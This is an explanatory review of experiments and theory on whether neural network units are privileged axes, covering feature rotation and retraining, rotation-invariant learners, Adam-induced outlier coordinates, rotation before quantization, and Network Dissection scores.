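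The permutation condition serves as the control, as the unrotated condition did for AlexNet, because the layer, the freezing and the 50 epochs of training are the same. If anything, this control was at a disadvantage, because its rescaling factors came from a lognormal distribution and can be very uneven. If their logarithms had a standard deviation of 1, the largest of 64 factors would typically be more than a hundred times the smallest. Such uneven scaling slows learning under plain gradient descent, but Godfrey and colleagues used Adam, which adjusts the step size of every weight separately and is much less affected.

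Adam's separate step sizes, however, make its behaviour depend on the axes. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trains transformers worse when the space of weights is randomly rotated. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports the same for a version of the language model GPT-2 with 125 million weights. Some of the rotation penalty might therefore come from Adam training poorly on rotated inputs, even where a good solution exists.

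The next experiment makes that unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) trained a Myrtle CNN to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies one step size to all weights. Their network probably included batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's values during training. Godfrey and colleagues had left it out to stay close to their theory. That difference would account for most of the gap between 87% and 92% accuracy.

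Their main procedure works through the network one layer at a time:

1. Multiply the first layer's pre-activations by a random rotation.
2. Freeze that layer and retrain all the others on the original training data.
3. Rotate the second layer's pre-activations, freeze the first two layers, and retrain the rest.
4. Continue in the same way through the remaining layers.

Even after retraining, the error rose significantly, and it rose further with each layer they rotated and froze. For comparison, they also took networks whose first few layers had random, untrained weights and trained only the later layers. The rotated layers increased the error about as much as the untrained ones. Like Godfrey and colleagues, they show the error rates only in a graph.

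In this procedure the damage can accumulate, because by the third layer the network has been through three rotations. Brown and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which they rotated and froze only one layer at a time. The error still rose significantly, and again rose more for deeper layers. If they froze only that layer, as their description suggests, then the layers before it could also adapt and still didn't repair the damage.

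Mixing the features of the first few layers harmed performance least. This fits an earlier finding, cited in the paper, that untrained random weights can replace the early layers of an image network with little loss of performance. If a layer's trained weights hardly matter, rotating them can't do much harm.

### Why the results look contradictory

| | Zhou and colleagues | Godfrey and colleagues | Brown and colleagues |
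|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AlexNet | Myrtle CNN | Myrtle CNN |
| Data | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 |
| Place of the rotation | After the ReLU and pooling | Before the ReLU | Before the ReLU |
| Layers that retrain | The top three, from new random weights | All later layers | All later layers (main version) |
| Original accuracy | 50.3% | About 87% | 92% |
| Comparison condition | No rotation: 51.9% | Permutation with rescaling: small loss relative to rotation | Untrained layers: about the same error as rotation |
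| Result of rotation | 51.7% | Much larger loss than from permutation | Large rise in error, worse in deeper layers |
| Canonicality test | Fails | Passes | Passes |

Zhou and colleagues concluded that a network can learn its task from a randomly rotated representation, while Brown and colleagues concluded that "we cannot use an arbitrary basis for the network". Without the details, these conclusions seem to contradict each other.

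Both results are correct for the place in the network where the features were mixed. In AlexNet, the first retrained weights receive the rotated values directly, so they can learn to undo the rotation. In the CIFAR-10 networks, a ReLU between the rotation and the first retrained weights sets about half of the rotated values to zero before they reach those weights. The first objector in the 2015 thread predicted this pattern without running an experiment.

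The experiments differ in other ways too, including the network, the data and the starting weights of the retrained layers. The cleanest comparison would rotate the same layer of one network, before its ReLU in one run and after it in another, and retrain the later layers identically. None of the three experiments did this. Godfrey and colleagues' comparison of matrices comes closest, because only the matrix changed, and the loss was much smaller when the next layer could undo it. Together with the algebra, this is good evidence that the ReLU's position explains most of the disagreement.

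It also limits what Brown and colleagues can claim. They showed that random rotations of a trained basis work badly, but not that only one basis works well. They acknowledge this because separately trained networks with similar accuracy end up with different units.

### Rotating an untrained layer

Rotating the pre-activations may hurt performance so much because the ReLU sets every negative number to zero. A rotation could make useful values negative, and the ReLU would then discard them. In that case, the drop would reflect how ReLUs work rather than anything the network has learned.

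An untrained layer is a way to check. Suppose every weight in the matrix W is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². The probability density of a column w of this matrix is then proportional to

exp(−‖w‖² / 2σ²)

which depends only on the column's length. A rotation Q preserves length, so Qw is exactly as probable as w. This holds for every column, and the columns are independent, so the rotated matrix QW has the same distribution as W. Biases usually start at zero, and rotating zeros gives zeros.

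Rotating an untrained layer therefore amounts to drawing another untrained layer. Freezing it and training the rest of the network must give the same average accuracy with or without the rotation, though a particular rotation may raise or lower it slightly. The ReLU still zeroes as many negative values as it does in a rotated trained network.

The equality is exact only for independent normal weights. PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, draws starting weights from a uniform distribution by default, and a rotation changes their distribution slightly. The difference should be tiny in a wide layer, because each pre-activation is a sum of many independent terms and is therefore close to normal either way.

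For comparison, Brown and colleagues plotted the error of networks whose early layers were untrained and unrotated. By the argument above, rotating those layers would have given the same curve on average. So a rotation does no harm to an untrained layer on average, but it removes roughly everything that a trained layer had gained from training. The ReLU alone can't explain that difference, so the drop in performance measures something that training put there.

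Each row of W is a filter, the pattern that one unit responds to. The rotation replaces each filter with a random blend of all the trained filters. The blends span the same space of patterns, and the layer as a whole stays exactly as sensitive to each direction in its input. Yet the rotated layer did about as badly as an untrained one. It should have done clearly better if training helped only by picking out the right space, which suggests that most of the benefit depends on which pattern goes through which unit's cut-off.

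Suppose one of a layer's 64 units has a pre-activation that is negative for nearly every photograph and strongly positive for those with whiskers. The ReLU then outputs zero unless there are whiskers, and the next layer gets a clean signal. After a random rotation, whiskers shift each of the 64 blends by only about 1/√64, or an eighth, of the original amount, and dozens of other patterns shift the same blends. No single cut-off then separates the photographs with whiskers from the rest, so the later layers have to reconstruct the distinction from 64 noisy numbers.

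The whiskers only make the example easy to follow. The argument works just as well for a unit that responds to a jumble of textures no one could describe, as long as its cut-off is in a useful place for the task. The random-weight control shows that training fitted the features to the axes, but not that they mean anything to a person.

### Transformers and larger models

Nobody appears to have repeated the rotate, freeze and retrain procedure on a transformer or a large modern image network in 2025 or 2026. The evidence that mixing pre-activations hurts a network even after retraining therefore comes from a five-layer image classifier. Elhage and colleagues trained language models with built-in rotations without hurting performance, but those rotations acted on the residual stream, where no nonlinearity applies.

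In the closest recent work, *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) retrained nothing. They rotated the residual-stream activations of 12 language models with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters, then measured how closely single coordinates matched outside targets, such as the units of another model. Their score is a correlation, so it doesn't measure whether mixing a network's axes would harm its performance.

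One of their results does resemble the random-weight control. They compared pairs of Pythia language models, whose developers released copies saved throughout training. The two models in each pair were the same size but had different random seeds. Before training, the correlation across the pair was on average only 0.003 higher for the original axes than for rotated ones, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. After 143,000 training steps the advantage was 0.014, and it had grown in all five sizes they tested, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Most of the growth came after about 30,000 steps.

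These numbers are small, but as in the image experiments, they suggest that the axes start out interchangeable, or nearly so, and that training changes this. Unlike in those experiments, the network doesn't seem to depend on the residual stream's axes. So training can partly align features with axes even where the network would work equally well without the alignment, and a representation can fail the canonicality test even though its axes aren't arbitrary.

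To repeat Brown and colleagues' experiment on a transformer, one would rotate the pre-activations inside a feed-forward block, freeze the matrix that produces them, and retrain the block's writing matrix and everything after it. The drop in performance would probably be smaller than in the Myrtle CNN whatever the axes are like, because the residual stream carries the block's input around the rotated block and later blocks could partly make up for a useless one. The experiment would therefore need two comparison runs with the same amount of retraining, one with an untrained matrix in place of the rotated one and one with the block removed. If removing the block barely lowers performance, we can't learn much about its axes by rotating it.

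## Learning methods that depend on the axes

All three retraining experiments used a neural network to learn from the mixed features. Other learning methods can give the opposite result on the same features. Some predict equally well however their input is rotated, so any representation they learn from must fail the canonicality test. Others predict much worse after mixing, even with no nonlinearity between the mixing and the learner.

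### Rotation-invariant learners

*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) defines a learning method as rotation-invariant if its predicted label for a new input stays the same when all the training inputs and the new input are rotated by the same matrix and the method is retrained from scratch. This must hold for every training set, every rotation and every new input. If training involves chance, the predictions with and without rotation only need to have the same probability distribution.

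Gradient descent on a fully connected network, where each unit receives every number from the layer before, is rotation-invariant if the starting weights are Gaussian. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, explain this with linear regression. Let the columns of X be the training inputs, y the correct answers and w the weights. One step of size η gives

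w_new = w − η X(Xᵀw − y)

Suppose a second person has the rotated inputs QX and starts from the rotated weights Qw. Their predictions are (QX)ᵀ(Qw) = XᵀQᵀQw = Xᵀw, the same as the first person's, so their errors are the same too. Their step gives

Qw − η QX(Xᵀw − y) = Q w_new

The second person's weights therefore remain a rotated copy of the first person's, and the two always make the same predictions. In practice the second person would draw new random weights, but a Gaussian distribution makes Qw just as likely as w, so the average results are the same. In a deeper network, the argument applies to each unit of the first layer, so the later layers receive the same inputs as before.

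This makes the AlexNet result less surprising. AlexNet is usually trained with SGD from Gaussian starting weights. If Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers this way, the layers had to reach the same accuracy on average with and without the rotation, whatever the features were. In that case, comparing accuracy could not have distinguished meaningful units from meaningless ones.

Other methods differ in how much mixing they tolerate. The first three rows below come from Li and colleagues' list for fully connected networks. Ng says the last two methods aren't rotation-invariant.

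| Learning method | Mixing that leaves its predictions unchanged |
|---|---|
| Newton's method (which also uses the curvature of the error), from all-zero weights | Any invertible matrix |
| SGD from Gaussian weights, with or without an L2 penalty | Rotations |
| Adam, or its older relative AdaGrad | Permutations and sign flips |
| Logistic regression with an L1 penalty | Permutations and sign flips |
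| Decision trees that split on one column at a time | Permutations and positive rescaling of single columns |

Logistic regression predicts yes or no from a weighted sum of the inputs. To discourage large weights, an L2 penalty adds up their squares and an L1 penalty adds up their absolute values. Suppose only one input out of 1,000 matters and it has a weight of 10, so the L2 penalty is 100 and the L1 penalty is 10. A random rotation spreads this weight over all 1,000 coordinates, at about 0.3 each. The L2 penalty is still 100, but the L1 penalty rises to about 250. The L1 penalty favours solutions that use few inputs, but after the rotation the correct solution uses all of them.

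Adam depends on the axes because it divides each coordinate of the gradient by that coordinate's recent size. On the first step, this leaves only the sign of each coordinate. If the gradient is (4, 1), Adam moves both weights equally, in the direction (1, 1). If we replace the two weights by their sum and difference, each divided by √2, the gradient becomes (5, 3)/√2, and Adam moves in the direction (1, 1) in the new coordinates. In the original coordinates, that direction is (1.41, 0), which changes only the first weight. SGD would move along (4, 1) in the original coordinates in either case.

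### How many examples a learner needs

Learners that are unaffected by rotation can need many more examples when only a few of the d inputs matter and the learner doesn't know which. Ng proved that in this setting, logistic regression with an L1 penalty can learn well from a number of examples that grows only in proportion to log d. He also proved that rotation-invariant learners need a number that grows at least in proportion to d in the worst case, even if the label depends only on whether a single input exceeds a threshold.

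The L1 result depends on the shape of the set of allowed weights. With d inputs, if the absolute values of the weights can add up to at most B, this set has only 2d corners. At each corner, one input has weight B or −B and the rest have weight zero. Averaging a limited number of corners gives a point close to any chosen point in the set, and specifying a corner takes only about log₂(2d) bits. Extra inputs therefore add few substantially different solutions that training could confuse with the right one.

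The argument for the other result starts from the harder problem of finding a flat boundary that could run in any direction. A standard theorem guarantees that every learner has some boundary and some distribution of inputs for which it needs a number of examples proportional to d. Ng rotates the inputs until this boundary is at right angles to the first axis, so that the answer is yes whenever the first input exceeds a threshold. A rotation-invariant learner makes the same predictions as before the rotation, so it needs as many examples for this very simple rule as it did for the original problem.

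Increasing the number of inputs, d, from 10 to 1,000 multiplies d by 100 but log d by only 3. If both kinds of learner needed 100 examples at d = 10, then at d = 1,000 the one that scales with log d would need about 300, and the one that scales with d would need about 10,000. The theorems don't specify the constants, so these counts only illustrate the difference in growth.

Ng also ran the comparison with 100 training examples, Gaussian inputs and one relevant input. With an L1 penalty, the error stayed very low even with 1,000 inputs, but with an L2 penalty it quickly approached 50%, which is no better than guessing. Rotating the inputs first would have removed the L1 penalty's advantage and left the L2 result unchanged.

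Li and colleagues give an example of a task that a rotation-invariant learner does badly on. Every input has d coordinates, all zero except one, which is 1 or −1. The label is the sign of that coordinate. With d = 1,000 and 500 training examples, at least 500 coordinates are zero in every training example. If a new input's nonzero coordinate is one of these, the input is at right angles to every training example, whatever its sign. A rotation-invariant learner's predictions can depend only on the lengths of the inputs and the angles between them, so the learner can only guess the label. It gets at least a quarter of all new inputs wrong. A method that always gives every coordinate the same weight could learn the task from one example.

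Convolutional networks share weights between positions in a similar way. Li and colleagues compared them with fully connected networks on a task with d Gaussian inputs, where the label is whether the first half of the inputs has a larger sum of squares than the second half. A convolutional network can learn this from a fixed number of examples, however large d is, while any rotation-invariant method needs a number of examples that grows like d².

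The d² comes from the number of tasks that are equivalent for such a method before training. Rotating Gaussian inputs doesn't change their distribution, so the method does equally well on every rotated version of the task. Each version splits the space into two perpendicular halves, and specifying the split takes d²/4 numbers, or 250,000 for d = 1,000. The convolutional network doesn't need to learn the split because its architecture already fixes the axes.

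This goes further than Ng's result because Li and colleagues' task is hard for all rotation-invariant methods, whereas Ng's hard problem may differ from method to method. Switching to Adam removes the rotation invariance but not the gap, because they found another task on which any permutation-invariant method needs at least on the order of d examples.

### Trees and neural networks on rotated tables

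Tables of data suit the canonicality test because people chose the columns and we already know they mean something. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared neural networks with ensembles of decision trees on 45 datasets. To test the effect of rotation, they used the 15 classification datasets with only numerical columns, taking at most 10,000 training examples from each. They gave every column a Gaussian distribution, applied a random rotation to the whole table, and trained each method on the result.

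The trees did better than the neural networks before the rotation, but the rotation reversed the order. Only the Resnet, here a fully connected network with connections that skip layers, kept its accuracy. The FT Transformer, which isn't rotation-invariant because it processes each column separately before combining them, scored below the Resnet after the rotation. The paper plots scores rescaled within each dataset, so the size of the drop can't be read as percentage points.

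The rotation made no visible difference to the Resnet's performance, even though Grinsztajn and colleagues probably trained it with a variant of Adam. Such optimizers aren't rotation-invariant, so the theory doesn't guarantee this result.

They then removed the less important half of the columns before rotating. All methods except the Resnet still lost accuracy, but less than with all the columns. This fits Ng's argument, because a rotation mixes useless columns into the useful ones and a learner then has to separate them again. Useless columns are common in these tables. A boosted ensemble of trees did almost as well without the less important half.

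Rotation hurts a decision tree because the tree splits the data by comparing one column at a time with a threshold. Suppose the correct answer is yes whenever x₁ ≥ 0, which takes one split. If we rotate x₁ and another column by 45 degrees to get u and v, the same rule becomes u + v ≥ 0, whose boundary is diagonal. The tree can only cut parallel to the axes, so it has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase.

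Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a square in u and v. One split at v = 0 misclassifies a quarter of them. A staircase with k equal steps misclassifies 1/(4k) of them, so reducing the error to 1% takes 25 steps, or 49 splits, and the tree has to learn every threshold from the data. Boosted trees do somewhat better because they add the outputs of many small trees and can build u + v from one staircase in u and another in v, but they still have to learn two long staircases instead of a single threshold.

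*Back To The Roots* (2023), an independent particle physics study, supports this result. It searched for rare events in simulated collisions and randomly rotated the measured quantities. With three columns of pure noise added, boosted trees did no better than chance after the rotation. A neural network got somewhat worse but stayed above chance.

*TabPFN* (2022) tested a transformer designed for small tables. Rotation harmed its performance, but less than it harmed boosted trees.

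Later work has challenged the trees' lead more than it has challenged the effect of rotation. In an appendix, Grinsztajn and colleagues report that the gap between trees and networks usually shrinks with 50,000 training examples. They also discuss evidence that a fully connected network can compete with boosted trees if it uses a large, tuned collection of regularisation methods. Neither point undermines the reversal after rotation. *Mixture of In-Context Prompters for Tabular PFNs* (2024) still cites boosted trees' lack of rotation invariance as a reason for their success.

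These tables are also the best evidence so far for the first objector's view in the 2015 thread. The same columns, mixed by the same matrix, pass the canonicality test when a tree learns from them and fail it when a Resnet does. Age and weight are meaningful columns whichever model is trained on them, so failing the test can't disqualify a representation. For a network's hidden layer, an L1-penalised read-out might be more informative than a fully connected one, because it would show whether a few units are enough to predict the answer, even when the mixing comes after the ReLU.

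### Adam and the residual stream

The optimizer that trains a network is also a learning method, and it may favour some axes inside the network. The residual stream is a good place to check, because nothing in the architecture favours any of its axes. With SGD and Gaussian starting weights, the argument about the two people applies again. Rotating the stream and all the matrices connected to it leaves the error unchanged and rotates the gradient steps in the same way, so every rotation of the trained stream is as probable as the one that training produced.

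In large trained transformers, however, certain coordinates of the stream can be up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues studied these outliers in the 200-million-parameter language model that they later rotated. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes had values above 6 or below −6.

They also measured kurtosis, because it doesn't depend on a cut-off. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the coordinates' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. Numbers from a standard normal distribution have a kurtosis of 3. If one of 1,280 such numbers is replaced by 20, the kurtosis rises to about 74. A random rotation turns each coordinate into a sum of many small contributions, which brings the kurtosis back to about 3. The trained model's kurtosis was far above 3 in its own axes and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation,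 so its axes were special.

The outliers remained when Elhage and colleagues used a version of the normalisation step that treats all directions alike, so that step wasn't the cause. Another possible cause was rounding, since computers store these numbers with limited precision. Their models with built-in rotations help test this explanation.

In the model with one shared rotation, each block's read undoes the rotation from the previous block's write. The blocks therefore do the same calculations as in an ordinary model, and only the stream between them is rotated. The outliers appeared inside the blocks, in the axes where the weights are stored, while the stream had a kurtosis of 3. When every read and write had its own rotation, the outliers almost disappeared from the blocks too. This model learned just as well, so the outliers seem to be a side effect of training that the network doesn't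 need.

Elhage and colleagues suspected by elimination that Adam caused the privileged basis, but they said they couldn't be certain. Caples and Neuhaus tested this in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained a 12-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The model developed outlier coordinates when trained with Adam, but its residual stream had no privileged basis when trained with SGD.

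The model is small, but the symmetry argument predicts this result for SGD at any size. How Adam produces the alignment is less clear. Caples wrote in a comment on the post that Adam's statistics for each coordinate "somehow" cause features to line up with the axes. He also guessed that the alignment would survive a switch from Adam to SGD halfway through training, because nothing in SGD would undo it.

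In the residual stream, the symmetry-breaking that the proposer wanted explained seems to come from how the optimizer stores its statistics, which is a poor reason to expect a single coordinate to be meaningful.

### Running Adam in rotated coordinates

If Adam favours the ordinary axes, it may also benefit from them. Maes and colleagues tested this by changing the coordinates in which Adam works, without changing the network itself. At each step, they calculated the gradient as usual, rotated it, let Adam compute an update, and rotated the update back.

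Mixing all the weights with such a rotation slowed GPT-2's training by 16% and a small image transformer's by 96%, but hardly affected ResNet-50, a convolutional image network. Mixing only weights that lead into the same unit did no significant harm and even helped GPT-2 slightly. Mixing weights within a layer did more harm, and mixing weights from different layers did the most.

This also explains why Elhage and colleagues could rotate the stream differently at every block without harming training. Their rotations changed how the blocks communicate, but each stored weight still belonged to one unit in one layer. Adam's advantage probably comes from keeping those weights separate, and probably has little to do with the axes of the residual stream.

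*Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* measured how rotating the coordinates affects Adam on a simple problem with 1,000 weights, where the error is bowl-shaped and much steeper along some axes than others. After 100 steps, Adam's remaining error was about 0.00002 in the original coordinates and 0.0025 in thoroughly rotated ones. A rotation-invariant variant of Adam, which uses one adaptive step size for all weights, reached 0.0041 in both.

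On GPT-2, however, rotated Adam did worse than this related method, so rotation removed all of Adam's advantage. Rotation removed only some of the advantage on a small convolutional network trained for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 in batches of 256 images, where the training loss was 0.036 with Adam, 0.049 with rotated Adam and 0.072 with SGD.

The ordinary axes aren't the best ones for Adam either. Maes and colleagues calculated a rotation from the gradient's singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions of a matrix. They updated the rotation every 200 steps, and GPT-2 trained faster than in its ordinary coordinates.

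### Rotation before quantization

Outlier coordinates cause a problem in quantization, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. Four bits allow only 16 values, which must be spaced widely enough to cover the largest number.

In the kurtosis example, one of the 1,280 coordinates is 20 and the others are typically around 1. Covering values up to 20 with seven steps on each side of zero makes the spacing about 2.9, so about 85% of the other coordinates, those between −1.4 and 1.4, round to zero. A random rotation spreads the outlier over all the coordinates. The largest value is then typically about 4 and the spacing about 0.6, so only about a fifth of the coordinates round to zero. The next layer's weights can absorb the inverse rotation as usual.

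*QuaRot* uses this to run whole language models in 4 bits. Its rotations are based on Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same size, so they spread an outlier evenly and are quick to apply. The 4-bit version of Llama-2 70B kept 99% of the original's performance on a set of tasks and processed prompts about twice as fast. The 6-bit and 8-bit Llama-2 models lost no performance.

All rotations are equivalent before rounding, but not after it. *DFRot* (2024) compared uniformly random rotations with randomised Hadamard matrices. Both helped a lot when rounding activations to 8 bits, but at 4 bits the Hadamard matrices were much better. SpinQuant, a later method described in *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025), uses gradient descent to look for the best rotation instead of choosing one at random.

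Mixing the features improves performance here, which makes this an odd case for the canonicality test. Rounding acts on each coordinate separately, as a ReLU does, so it makes the axes matter. The axes that Adam produced happen to be bad for rounding. Under the proposal, only a drop in performance shows that the axes matter, so this improvement would count as a failure and the axes as arbitrary. But if the axes really were arbitrary, a random rotation would neither help nor harm performance.

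### Training without outliers

Researchers have also tried to prevent the outliers during training. Some recent attempts use Muon, an optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains that Adam rescales the update to each weight separately, while Muon multiplies the averaged gradient M of a weight matrix by (MMᵀ)^(−1/2), which makes the update equally large along all of the matrix's main directions.

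Muon's update doesn't favour any axes. If someone rotates M to QM, the update becomes

(QMMᵀQᵀ)^(−1/2) QM = Q(MMᵀ)^(−1/2)QᵀQM = Q(MMᵀ)^(−1/2)M

which is the old update, rotated. By the symmetry argument, a transformer trained entirely with Muon from Gaussian weights should have no special axes in its residual stream, provided that its normalisation has no separate gain for each coordinate. In practice, Adam usually still trains the embeddings and biases, and could bring the axes back through them.

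*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes Outlier-Safe Pre-Training, an attempt to close these gaps. It combines Muon with a normalisation step that uses a single scale for all coordinates, and adds a projection after the embeddings. A model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained this way on a trillion tokens (pieces of text), degraded much less when rounded to 4 bits than a comparison model trained with Adam. The survey cautions that the architecture changed along with the optimizer, so the improvement can't be attributed to Muon alone.

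The evidence from fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, is more mixed. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), models tuned with Muon lost less performance from quantization than models tuned with Adam on six of eight benchmarks. The kurtosis of their activations explained this only in part. On one benchmark, the Muon model lost less performance even though its kurtosis was slightly higher.

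Several large models were trained with optimizers other than Adam for most of their weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as models pretrained with Muon, and Kimi K2 was trained with a variant of it. Findings about special coordinates in Adam-trained models may not hold for these models, and checking would require measuring their residual streams.

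Muon also affects robustness and transfer, two other items on the proposer's list. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, found that features learned with Muon held up better on corrupted images and text and transferred better to new tasks. They didn't test whether the axes were special. But if Muon leaves the residual stream without special axes, as the symmetry argument suggests, then a network can become more natural by those two standards while its residual stream becomes less canonical.

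## Scoring meaning instead of accuracy

The proposer wanted to know whether units are more meaningful than their blends, which accuracy measures only indirectly. Several researchers have instead directly compared what the units and the blends respond to.

This version of the test doesn't change the network. We record a layer's list of numbers h for many inputs, multiply every list by the same random rotation Q, and examine each entry of Qh, which is a blend of the original units, as if it were a unit. The network would be equally accurate in either set of coordinates if the rest of the network compensated for the rotation, so if the original units are easier to interpret than the blends, the axes must be the reason. The test no longer depends on a network performing worse without meaningful coordinates, but it needs a way to score meaning.

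### Judging top images by eye

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made this comparison in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), two years before the LessWrong thread. Their paper was one of the two that the proposer linked. Researchers usually interpreted a unit by finding the images that activated it most and looking for something they had in common. Szegedy and colleagues did this for single units and for random directions, using images that the network hadn't trained on. For a unit, they picked the images with the highest value of that unit. For a random direction v, they picked the images with the highest v · h, a weighted sum of all the units with random weights.

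Szegedy and colleagues printed results for two networks. In a convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a rounded lower stroke, and the top images for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, too, the photographs for random directions seemed as closely related as those for units. The researchers concluded that a layer's own axes are no better than random ones for inspecting it, and that most of the meaning is in the whole space of activations rather than in individual units.

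The evidence for this was thin. The researchers judged a few selected rows of images by eye. They didn't count how many units or directions showed a pattern, or check how often people find one in a random handful of images. Some of the patterns were also loose. One unit's caption describes it as responding to a round upper stroke or a straight lower stroke, which fits many digits.

Even a random direction can produce top images that belong together. Suppose a layer has 100 units, and ten of them each respond to a different digit, with an average value of 10 for that digit and 0 for the others. Every unit has noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. A random direction of length 1 gives each unit a weight of roughly 0.1 or −0.1, so each digit's average along that direction is a random number with a standard deviation of about 1. Among ten such numbers, the highest is typically about 1.5 and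 the next about 1.0, while the noise along the direction still has a standard deviation of 0.3.

Suppose the 3s have the highest average and the 8s the next highest. With 1,000 images of each digit, almost all of the top eight images will then be 3s, and anyone who looks only at those will conclude that the direction detects 3s. But if we put a cut-off halfway between the two averages, nearly a fifth of the 3s fall below it and nearly a fifth of the 8s fall above it. The unit for 3s would make almost no mistakes. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that their method explains a network's behaviour only on a particular subset of inputs.

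### Network Dissection

The study in which Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet on rotated features was mainly about a scoring method called Network Dissection. It scores a layer in six steps:

1. Collect images in which people have labelled the pixels. The collection covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts of objects, whole objects and scenes.
2. Run the network on every image and record one unit's value at every position. Set a threshold that only the top 0.5% of these values exceed.
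3. Enlarge the unit's map of values to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept, and divide by the pixels that are at least one of the two. The counts run over the whole dataset, except for images with no labels of the concept's kind.
5. Call the unit a detector of the concept if this overlap is above 0.04. If several concepts qualify, keep the one with the largest overlap.
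6. Repeat for every unit. The layer's score is the number of distinct concepts that have a detector.

Suppose the images contain a million pixels, of which 8,000 show cats. The unit marks 5,000 pixels, and 1,500 of these show cats. The overlap is

1,500 / (5,000 + 8,000 − 1,500) = 1,500 / 11,500 ≈ 0.13

so the unit counts as a cat detector. Now take a random blend that also marks 5,000 pixels, of which only 400 show cats. Its overlap is 400 / 12,600, or about 0.03, which is too low. The blend still carries some information about cats, because cats take up 8% of its marked pixels and only 0.8% of all pixels.

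The cut-off is easy to meet. In this example, slightly more than 500 shared pixels would be enough, even though almost 90% of the pixels marked by the unit would then show something other than a cat. "Detector" is therefore a strong word for some of these units.

Reordering the units can't change a layer's score. Multiplying each unit by its own positive number can't change it either, because each unit's threshold is always set at the top 0.5% of its own values. The retraining experiments needed a separate control to distinguish blending from reordering and rescaling, but this score doesn't.

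### What a rotation did to the score

Zhou and colleagues tested two explanations for interpretable units. If Szegedy and colleagues were right that almost any direction in the layer is interpretable, a rotation would replace one set of detected concepts with another of about the same size. If training instead aligns concepts with particular units, a rotation should reduce the number of concepts detected.

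They took an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene and applied a uniformly random rotation to the 256 units of conv5, its last convolutional layer. The rotated layer had 80% fewer distinct detectors. Zhou and colleagues then repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on a larger set of scenes and one on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of objects. The number of detectors fell in both, and it fell further in the scene network, which had more detectors to begin with.

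They also tried partial rotations. Any rotation of 256 coordinates turns a set of perpendicular planes, each by its own angle. A partial rotation turns each plane by the same fraction α of its full angle, so a plane that turns 90 degrees in the full rotation turns 45 degrees at α = 0.5. The number of detectors fell as α rose from 0 to 1. Blends that were still close to the original units lost only part of the score, which makes it less likely that the 80% loss came from something peculiar to fully random directions.

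By this measure, AlexNet's features pass a version of the canonicality test, though they failed when the score was accuracy after retraining. The proposer's unstated premise is therefore false for this network. Its units were far easier to name than their mixtures, yet it could do without them with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Why the two studies disagree

For each of several concepts, Zhou and colleagues compared the best single unit with the best detector in the rotated layer. For most concepts, the unit had better top images and better overlap with the concept. Heads were an exception, because the rotated detector's top images looked highly consistent, although its overlap over the whole dataset was lower than the unit's.

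Anyone using Szegedy and colleagues' method would have called that blend a head detector. As in the digit example, top images come from the extreme end of a direction, where one kind of input can dominate even if the direction separates the kinds poorly elsewhere. Network Dissection uses the top 0.5% of values from every image, which is still only part of the range but far more than a handful of pictures. It also counts the cats that the unit missed, which top images never include.

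This is probably most of the explanation, but the studies also differed in other ways. Szegedy and colleagues focused on the last feature layer, which in AlexNet comes after conv5, and they compared whole images rather than pixels. The units in that layer may really be less distinctive.

### Objections to the score

Network Dissection scores units only against its list of concepts. As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, a unit that responds to something people would recognise scores badly if that thing isn't on the list. The method also limits how large or small a detectable concept can be. In the million-pixel example, a concept that covers more than 125,000 pixels can't have an overlap above 0.04, even if all 5,000 marked pixels belong to it. Nor can a concept that covers fewer than 200 pixels, even if all of its pixels are marked.

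These limits make the absolute number of detectors hard to interpret, but they apply equally to units and blends. They could explain the 80% loss only if the blends responded to recognisable things missing from the list while the units responded to things on it. This seems unlikely, because the labels came mostly from existing image collections that nobody designed around AlexNet's units.

Zhou and colleagues also asked people to check the labels. Raters saw a unit's top image patches with a description and voted on whether the description fitted most of them. For conv5, 71% of the votes on Network Dissection's labels were positive, compared with 91% for descriptions that people had written. For the first layer, only 37% were positive. As in the 2013 study, the raters saw only top patches, so the check shows that the labels are reasonable for those patches but can't show that the unit responds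 to nothing else.

Another objection is that the method counts only matches between one unit and one concept. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* makes a more general version of this objection, and Zhou and colleagues themselves expected many concepts to match a combination of several units. A score that counted matches with any weighted sum of units wouldn't change under a rotation, so the rotated layer's low score doesn't mean it lost any concepts.

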